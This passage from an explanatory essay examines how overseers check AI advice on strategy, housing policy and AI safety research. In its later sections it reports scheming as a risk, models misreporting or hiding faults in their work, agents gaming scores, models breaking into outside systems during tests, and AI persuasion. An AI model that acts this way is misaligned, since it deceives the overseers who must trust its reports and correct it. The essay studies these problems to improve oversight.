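| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

Otis and colleagues had planned to compare weak and strong performers before they saw the results, so they did not look for a split after finding no average effect. The statistical evidence is better for the harm to weaker businesses than for the benefit to stronger ones. In their online appendix, they correct for the number of comparisons and get p-values of 0.02 for the harm and 0.09 for the benefit.

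The researchers' explanation changed as they analysed the conversations. The 2024 working paper suggested that weaker performers had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no sign that the questions or the advice explained the split in results, and attributed it to which suggestions the owners carried out. The appendix gives an example list of suggestions in which cutting prices would hurt a business and renting out new gaming accessories would help it.

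If that is right, the owners acted as overseers, and the value of the AI system depended on how well they could tell good suggestions from bad. The weaker half would have been better off without the advice. But the stronger owners may also have had more money or skill to carry out good ideas, which is different from being better at recognising them.

The trial produced an answer within months because it had hundreds of comparable businesses and a control group. It measured the average effect of having the mentor, so it couldn't show whether any one suggestion was right for a particular shop. A sensible investment can also look like a loss after only two months. The 322 owners were scattered across Kenya, so their competitors mostly had no mentor. If every shop on a street had one, price cuts might cancel each other out and the results could be quite different.

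### Grades for strategic advice

| Criterion | Board game | Forecast that resolves within a year | Routine business advice | One-off strategic decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Feedback delay | Strong | Strong or partial | Partial | Partial or weak |
| Ground truth | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Cost of error | Strong | Depends on the decision | Partial | Weak |

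An overseer can partly check a forecast before the outcome is known by looking at its sources, the market price and the forecaster's record. Routine advice gets a partial grade for verifiability because a company with many branches can try it in some of them first. A merger or an invasion can't be tested this way. The ground truth for such decisions is still partial, because people can eventually see whether the plan met its aim, but not whether another plan would have done better.

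AI systems surpassed their overseers at chess and Go years ago. They now forecast events a few months away better than most people and roughly as well as the best human forecasters. The Kenyan trial found no clear average benefit from AI advice, but it used GPT-4, a model from 2023. No comparable trial has shown whether 2026 models give better strategic advice than an experienced manager.

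## Is there a right answer against which policy advice can be checked?

Members of a city council may agree about everything a housing policy will do and still vote on opposite sides, whereas company directors usually agree that they want profit even when they disagree about a merger. If an AI system advises a council to give poor families rent vouchers so they can move to better-off districts, its advice rests on three claims. The forecast is that a certain number of families will move and that their children will earn a certain amount as adults. The counterfactual claim is that the same children would have earned less without the vouchers. The value judgement is that this gain is worth the cost to taxpayers.

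If a council adopts a policy, it can eventually check the forecast in the advice against what happened, as a company can with forecasts about its rivals. As with a merger, nobody can see what would have happened without the policy, so researchers can only estimate it. Later events can't settle the value judgement in the advice.

### A housing experiment that took twenty years

In 1994 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. Over four years it enrolled 4,604 families from housing projects in poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, and assigned them at random to three groups. It offered one group a rent voucher that, for the first year, could be used only in districts with a poverty rate below 10%. It offered another group an ordinary voucher, and a control group no voucher.

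Early studies found that moving improved adults' mental and physical health and made families safer, but had no significant effect on the earnings of adults or older children. The final official evaluation, published in 2011 with data up to 2008, found no effect on children's economic outcomes either. In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) used tax records up to 2012 and separated the children by age. For children under 13 when their families joined, the offer of a restricted voucher raised income in their mid-twenties by $1,624 a year. Only 48% of these children's families used the voucher, so the gain for children who moved was larger, about $3,477 or 31%. Children aged 13 to 18 earned slightly less than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. Adults' earnings did not change.

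Chetty and colleagues also reran their analysis with the data and methods of earlier researchers to find out why those researchers had missed the gain:

| Whose earnings, and when | Estimated effect per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the start, aged 24 or over in 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| Children of all ages at the start, aged 24 or over in 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |
| Under 13 at the start, aged 24 or over in 2008 | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
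| Under 13 at the start, earnings at ages 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |

Researchers usually treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. In 2008 the estimate for young children was already large, but it rested on only 552 observations. Most of these children were still too young to have adult earnings, and averaging their results with those of teenagers hid the gain.

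An adviser who predicted in 1994 that the vouchers would help young children earn more as adults would therefore have looked wrong in 2011. An overseer relying on the best evaluation then available would have marked down good advice. This is worse than having no feedback, because the overseer might have trained a system on that mistaken verdict.

The 2016 finding also has weaknesses. Researchers had already divided the families by sex, race and city, and anyone who tries enough divisions will find an effect somewhere by chance. But Chetty and colleagues had reason to expect age to matter before they looked. Two of them had earlier studied more than five million families that moved, and found that each childhood year in a better area raised adult earnings. They also ran a test that allowed for the many subgroups, and found that results this strong would turn up less than one time in a hundred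 if the vouchers had no effect on young children.

### Seventy-three teams and one question

Unlike Moving to Opportunity, most policies have no control group, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the policy from data in which many things changed at once. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tested how much such estimates depend on who makes them. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries, along with figures on immigration, and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care.

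The teams produced 1,253 estimates. With each team weighted equally, more than half were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were clearly negative and 16.9% were clearly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in total. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it. No team chose to revise its results after seeing the others'.

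Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 decisions the teams had made, such as which survey question and statistical method to use, and tried to predict the results from them. Over 95% of the variation in results remained unexplained. Teams with more expertise did not get noticeably different results, so a minister could not have found the right answer by hiring the most experienced team.

The disagreement is a little smaller than it sounds, because "rejected" could mean only that a team found no clear evidence, and most estimates were close to zero. The topic may also be unusually contested. But *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) examined one claim from each of 100 published studies, and at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a set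 tolerance, although a result outside that tolerance can still point in the same direction.

Researchers also disagree about why the 73 teams reached different results. The 2022 paper found that the researchers' own views on immigration hardly mattered. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same results and concluded that teams in favour of immigration had chosen methods that produced more positive estimates. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that this conclusion depended on a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams. When they corrected the error, the link was no longer significant. Other researchers can confirm a coding error, but the rest of the dispute is about which statistical method is appropriate, and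 no new observation will settle that.

### Policy questions that a trial can answer

Governments can check many policies much better than this if they can treat some people or places differently from others. In a pilot, they try a policy in a few places first. In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident divides people into comparable groups without any researcher planning it.

| Policy question | How to check it | What the check can miss |
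|---|---|---|
| Which tax reminder gets more people to pay | Send different letters at random | Very little, and the answer comes within weeks |
| Whether vouchers or cash payments help families | Choose among applicants by lottery | Effects that take decades, or that appear only when everyone is eligible |
| Whether a new way of teaching reading works | Pilot it in randomly chosen schools | Whether other schools would carry it out as well |
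| What a benefit with an age limit does | Compare people just above and just below the limit | Effects on people far from the limit |
| Whether to join a currency union or sign a treaty | No comparison group exists | Nearly everything about the counterfactual |

Oregon, for example, held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Researchers compared winners and losers about two years later and found that insurance had reduced depression and financial strain but had no clear effect on blood pressure. Reasonable people had predicted otherwise, and the lottery made it possible to tell whose predictions about these outcomes were right.

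A successful trial can still mislead a government about a national policy. When a few thousand families use vouchers to move to better districts, rents there hardly change. If every poor family in the country received a voucher, landlords might raise rents, and the districts would change as people arrived. The trial measures the effect of moving into a district as it was before the policy.

People can also disagree about how to analyse a randomised trial. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyse three datasets in nearly 5,000 runs. One dataset came from METR's randomised trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. On that dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 66 percentage points between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents encouraged to search for support. The gap was smaller on the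 other two datasets, neither of which came from an experiment. Agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible differed much less, so most of the gap came from the instruction to search. Governments can limit such searching by publishing the method of analysis before anyone sees the results.

### Disagreement that remains when the facts are settled

Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a child at about age eight raises the child's lifetime earnings by $302,000. Most of that money arrives decades later, so if a council discounts future money by 3% a year, the gain is worth $99,000 at the time of the move. If a programme cost $150,000 per child, the gain would exceed the cost without discounting but fall short of it at 3%. Two people could therefore accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether the programme is worth funding.

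The choice of discount rate is partly technical, since the council could have invested the money elsewhere, but it also reflects how much people today should give up for people in the future. An AI adviser that uses 3% without mentioning it has made part of the council's decision. The council can guard against this by asking for the result at several rates.

Other disagreements are about who gains and who loses, rather than about money. If the small loss among teenagers is real, a voucher helps an eight-year-old at the expense of a fifteen-year-old sibling. One council member may add up the gains and losses, while another may refuse to make any child worse off. Sometimes a policy does well enough to satisfy nearly everyone. Chetty and colleagues calculate that, if the gains last, the extra tax these children pay will cover the additional cost of the vouchers over public housing, but few policies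 pay for themselves.

Some philosophers think that moral questions have right answers, but there is no agreed way to check them, so an AI system's greater knowledge gives it less of an advantage on these questions than in forecasting. A council member who cannot follow a statistical model can still decide how much weight to give teenagers' interests, as long as the adviser keeps that question separate from the statistics.

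### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Reviewers usually see a finished analysis and judge whether its method is sound. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how much protection this gives. They gave AI agents the same data and instruction to be rigorous, but assigned opposing beliefs to different agents. For example, half the agents were told to believe that immigration increases support for welfare, and half that it reduces it. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one.

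The agents' reports tended to agree with their assigned beliefs, even after the researchers had scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes. In the first round of analysis, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap grew as the agents chose what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. An agent that believed in a positive effect treated a negative result as a flaw to correct, while an agent on the other side accepted a similar result as evidence.

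Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then examined 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each. For 31 of the 40 (78%), a majority of the three found no major errors. An AI reviewer passed 137 of all 160 reports (86%), and its pass rate did not differ significantly between the two sides. When reports of a positive effect and reports of a negative effect pass equally often, approval barely helps an overseer decide which to believe. The ratio t/f is then close to 1 for that question, even if review catches incompetent work.

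The reviewers saw a summary of the reported model and none of the other 99. An overseer would have an easier job with all 100, because they could see whether the reported result is typical. Without that record, selective reporting is very cheap. Each analysis cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, so a lobby group could buy 100 for about $168 and publish the one it likes best.

Asking several AI systems doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents independently tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed much as human teams do. An overseer who sees all the results can use them to judge how uncertain the answer is.

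### Advice that persuades

Overseers also receive policy advice as argument, and AI systems have become very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included international debating champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

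| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Of these debaters, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI system that had beaten them. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Before that, it wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic,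 talking to a professional canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The accuracy of a persuader's claims seemed to matter little to participants. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. So an overseer who finds an AI system's memo convincing has learned little about whether its facts are right.

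But these participants were online volunteers, and nobody would hold them responsible for their answers. A civil servant can check sources, ask a colleague to argue the other side and wait a week. The AI systems were also told to persuade. An AI adviser may not be, though training it on people's approval could make it more persuasive too. Participants who changed their minds about a policy proposal weren't necessarily mistaken, because some of the arguments may have been good. Knowing the subject helped only slightly, as AI's lead over people was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

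The shift caused by AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after their conversations. A government that waits between reading the advice and voting on it may escape much of the effect, but one that votes the same afternoon will not. The experiments also give a reason to limit the length of memos, since an overseer can check 12 claims more thoroughly than 37.

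### Mistakes on a national scale

A wrong policy can affect everyone in a country at once, which leaves no comparison group that might expose the mistake. Reversing the policy is slow because people build their lives around it. In the 1950s St. Louis built Pruitt-Igoe, a public housing project of 33 tower blocks. By the time the city began to demolish it in 1972, a generation of children had grown up there.

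A pilot can prevent such losses, but only if the answer comes soon enough. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit B and a 40% chance of doing twice as much harm. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of 0.6B − 0.4 × 2B, or −0.2B, so the government should refuse. If a small pilot could quickly show whether the policy works, the government would adopt it only if it did, and the expected value would rise to about 0.6B. If the pilot took twenty years, as Moving to Opportunity did, discounting at 3% a year would cut that to 0.33B, and a generation would have gone without a policy that probably works.

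Many people also share responsibility for the result. An AI system may draft the analysis, an official may edit it, a minister may approve the policy, a legislature may vote on it and local agencies may carry it out. Each can reasonably assume that somebody else has checked the numbers. The United States had changed presidents twice between the start of the experiment and the publication of Chetty and colleagues' results. A surgeon learns within days that a patient has died, but an official who approved bad housing advice may never learn that it was bad, and so has little chance to get better at judging such advice.

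### Grades for policy advice

| Criterion | Forecast for the policy adopted | Effect that a trial can measure | Effect of a one-off national policy | Which outcome is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Feedback delay | Partial or weak | From strong to weak | Weak | Weak |
| Ground truth | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Cost of error | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |

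Trials get a range of grades for feedback delay because testing a tax letter takes weeks and testing a childhood programme takes decades. They get only a partial grade for cost of error because a mistake harms only the participants, at least until a government extends the policy to everyone. A one-off national policy is weak on ground truth because no one can observe what would have happened without it, and competent analysts can disagree even about the direction of its effect.

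AI systems are better than their overseers at persuading people by text, and faster at producing analysis that reviewers will accept. They rival the best human forecasters when predicting a few months ahead. It is much harder to tell whether they estimate the effects of policies more accurately than economists do, because on most of these questions nobody has the right answer to compare their estimates with.

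## Is research on AI safety harder to check than other research?

AI safety research tries to answer questions such as whether a powerful AI system would turn on people if it had the chance. It also tries to make systems behave as people intend, which researchers call alignment. AI systems already do some of this research, and several authors rank parts of it among the hardest work to evaluate. A government can often try a policy in one town first, but a developer can't test a powerful system by giving it a real chance to turn on people, because that could lead to the harm the developer wants to prevent.

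### How honest AI researchers could still mislead

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI systems researches whether the next one is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, the developer releases the system, which then joins the research on its own successor. The paper assumes that the AI researchers aren't scheming either, and argues that the plan could fail anyway:

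- The assessment rests on proxy measures, because nobody can directly measure how a powerful system would behave when it matters.
- The pieces of evidence share assumptions and methods, so their errors are correlated.
- People's judgement of what the proxies show, and of how the evidence adds up, is systematically flawed.
- Errors by AI systems are harder to spot than errors by people.
- A wrong assessment may come to light only after the released system has done harm.

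If all this is right, a developer could release a dangerous system while sincerely believing it safe.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR. Reviewers can examine the report's reasoning, but a year without a catastrophe would not show that "very low" was the right estimate.

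### What the proxies show

Safety researchers use honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal states. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a more capable model in a new situation. Doctors made a similar inference when they assumed that drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats would save lives, until a trial showed that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Nobody can run an equivalent trial for catastrophic behaviour by an AI system.

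There is less reason to think AI safety research is harder to check than other research when it studies everyday faults. If a released model flatters its users or invents sources, people notice, and researchers can compare their test results with how the model behaves in use.

### Ten papers with one assumption

The institute's example of correlated evidence is a set of ten papers that each suggest the next system isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the overseer starts with a 20% probability that the system is scheming. A system that isn't scheming passes the test in every paper, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. But if the theory is wrong, a scheming system passes them all. Let u be the probability that the theory is wrong. After n passes, the odds that the system is scheming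 are

0.25 × (u + (1 − u)/2ⁿ)

where 0.25 is the starting odds of 20 to 80.

| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if the theory is certainly right | Probability of scheming if the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

Ninety more papers of the same kind would achieve almost nothing, but research that cut the chance of the theory being wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the ten-paper figure to about 0.3%. By the threshold given earlier, an overseer who ignores the shared assumption would release the system even if a mistake did 4,000 times as much harm as a success did good. Accounting for the assumption lowers that limit to about 40 times.

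Other fields have this problem too, and the paper suggests borrowing a method from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. But the map can include only dependencies that somebody has noticed, and AI researchers with the same weights and training data may share some that nobody has noticed. An overseer could instead rely on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

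### How well reviewers spot the errors

The institute bases its claim that human judgement is systematically flawed mainly on the history of science, including the long belief in the aether. There is also evidence from AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. This shows that reviewers are inconsistent, which a larger panel could partly correct. But the institute's argument requires reviewers to be wrong in the same direction, and there is less evidence for that than for its other premises.

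The paper gives several reasons why errors by AI systems are harder to spot, including optimisation pressure, the volume of work to review, and mistakes that no person would make. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test to the model taking it, which a reviewer may not think to look for. Many current errors are still fairly easy to catch, according to the paper.

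Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on systems that oversell their work, gives examples from his own projects. He asked a model to write a set of questions that each took several steps to answer, but the questions it wrote gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a tidy sample without mentioning the fault, but it identified the fault immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. In another project, a model merged several attempts at a task without making clear that one of them involved cheating. Separate AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them, occasionally even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for.

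These examples come mostly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually long and difficult tasks. They show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often, or how much of it is due to tasks being hard to check rather than hard to do. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

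### When a mistake comes to light

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. The institute argues that alignment research has no safe way to do this, because a wrong assessment is tested only when the system is released. Carlsmith similarly argues that if bad research on making AI more capable ruins a training run, the team can start another, but after a flawed safety assessment there may be no second chance for anyone.

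People can still learn from the failures of less dangerous systems, though sometimes slowly. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and disclosed three in July 2026. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company identified in August. Evidence of that incident had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, but the company could still investigate it. The institute's premise is most convincing for future systems that could do irreversible harm.

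### The case for optimism

Carlsmith regards much safety research as normal science. For example, researchers found that models trained on insecure code misbehaved in unrelated ways, and other people can repeat that experiment. He thinks the field even has advantages over biology, because researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. He worries more about the field's conceptual work, which includes theories of agency, descriptions of possible threats, and overall strategy.

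He hopes that AI systems good at the empirical part could help people evaluate the conceptual part. They could, for instance, put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which methods help readers find them. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good at safety research as the best human researchers without first making major conceptual advances.

The main question is whether success on work that people can check carries over to work that they can't. The institute objects that nobody can measure this directly without a way to evaluate the harder work. Testing with planted mistakes answers this objection only if they resemble natural ones. Carlsmith also grants that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to fit the different kinds of evidence together, and on this point he and the institute are fairly close.

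He is somewhat reassured by commercial incentives, since companies need to solve similar evaluation problems to automate other fields. Greenblatt doubts that these incentives will be enough. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he called research on AI capabilities "pretty verifiable". A team trying to double training speed, for example, can see when it is halfway there. Companies might therefore automate capabilities research without learning to judge conceptual work on safety.

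### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI researchers on ten problems that already had benchmarks, among them deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model and tried them out. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated for each

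(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

which is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training had closed. A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The program combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their results and their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the human researchers could not revise their ideas.

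The study also shows the limits of proxies. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. In an extra run on sycophancy, agents that had to propose novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but their best method did worse in a separate audit that used simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is also a proxy for real use, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

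Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. But Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks that a different reviewer would have caught.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had used the same kind of audit as its target, so the score is weaker evidence than a fresh test would provide. In all these experiments, people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, so the results are evidence about measurable work but provide little evidence about the judgement needed to choose the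 measures.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested that judgement more directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables has changed. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

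The agents did all the engineering themselves, but were poor at deciding what evidence would answer the question. In the work on tables, the agent gave up all six of its approaches after small tests, within fourteen hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. The author who graded it called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer inside the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

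Two questions are a small sample, and only the one about personas is close to safety research. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result does not fully match the institute's fears, because the experts recognized the bad work. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, unlike the models in Greenblatt's account, though these agents knew they were being evaluated. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that an overseer of new research will rarely have.

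The experiment also doesn't show that AI reviewers could replace the experts. The internal reviewer's false acceptance rate looks low because it rejected both bad papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Neither paper was good, so nobody knows how often the internal reviewer would accept good work.

### Grades for AI safety research

| Criterion | Empirical work on a measurable failure | Conceptual work and overall safety assessments |
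|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Partial | Weak |
| Feedback delay | Strong | Weak |
| Ground truth | Partial | Partial or weak |
| Cost of error | Partial | Weak |

The empirical part of AI safety research is about as easy to check as other experimental science, and much faster. It gets partial grades for verifiability and ground truth because a model may behave differently in use than it does on a benchmark. An error in an experiment on a small model does little harm by itself, but can do more if a developer relies on the result when releasing a larger model.

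Conceptual research on AI safety is about as hard to check as advice on a one-off national policy, and a mistake in it could do more damage. A particular system either is or isn't scheming, though people can see this only through proxies. But people may never settle whether a theory of agency is the right one.

AI systems can already search for fixes to a measured failure faster than their overseers can. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. But in mid-2026, AI systems were still clearly worse than experienced researchers at judging which experiments would answer an open question and whether the experiments had answered it.

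## In which fields do AI-assisted checking methods help?

The AI agents that did badly on open research questions could still help an overseer if they are good at finding faults in other systems' work. Most methods of scalable oversight, the research on helping weaker overseers judge stronger systems, rely on this kind of help. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that such methods typically exploit special structure in a problem, such as being divisible into parts or having answers that are easier to check than to produce. Fields differ in how much of this structure their problems have.

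### What each method needs from a field

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and try to expose each other's mistakes. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. The hope is that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend, making honesty the best way to win. Debate works best when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge can check, such as a clause in a contract. It helps less with questions such as whether a country should join a currency union, because both sides can quote eminent economists.

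In AI critique, one system does the work, another lists the faults it finds, and the overseer confirms or dismisses each one. The method works only for errors that somebody can point out, such as an input that crashes a program, and not for a poor sense of what matters in a strategy paper. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

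Decomposition splits a task into pieces that the overseer can judge, so the task must have separable parts. An overseer could check the wages, rent and expected sales in a business plan one at a time. But if the plan assumes that higher wages will bring in more customers, each part can look reasonable while the plan as a whole is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the same idea to disputes by having AI systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

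Developers can also train an evaluator on easy problems, which people can check, and then use it to supervise harder ones. In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels the hard problems as well as it can, and developers hope the stronger system will learn what the supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. Both methods need easy cases that resemble the hard ones. They are therefore better suited to algebra, where school problems resemble harder ones fairly closely, than to deciding whether to go to war, which is not much like an easier task such as forecasting next month's sales.

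### Debate with and without hidden evidence

Early experiments on debate mostly used one reading task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended them to nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

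| Kind of task | Debate against consultancy | Debate against a judge with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with the article hidden from the judge | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge | Better | Small gain or none for judges somewhat weaker than the debaters |
| Questions with images | Better | No clear difference |

The last column is more informative because consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. Debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. A tool confirmed that their quotations were genuine. Even then, judges did better by reading the article themselves, which suggests that debate helped mainly by giving them evidence they lacked.

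Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it persuaded judges equally often whether it was right or wrong. This means t/f, as defined earlier, was about 1, so a judge's verdict was no evidence of whether the answer was right. When the AI faced an opponent, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones.

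All the models in that study are now old. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to code and logic with newer ones, using 976 programming-contest problems and 120 grid puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The table shows how the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last column covers only the judge's correct verdicts.

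| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score | How often the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
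| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

The last two changes could easily be chance, and the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer could measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, so one round of critique did as well as a full debate.

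Where the critic helped, it cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of rejecting good work about the same. A cut of this size helps much more in a field where checking already works fairly well. Suppose 80% of the work in a batch is good, and the overseer accepts 90% of that good work. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 80% to 70% raises the share of accepted work that is good from 81.8% to 83.7%. Cutting it from 20% to 10% raises that share from 94.7% to 97.3%, so the share that is bad falls by nearly half.

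### Training against a critic

Judging finished work more accurately doesn't guarantee better training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a second copy of it criticized them. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in the solution's favor, r, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure the results.

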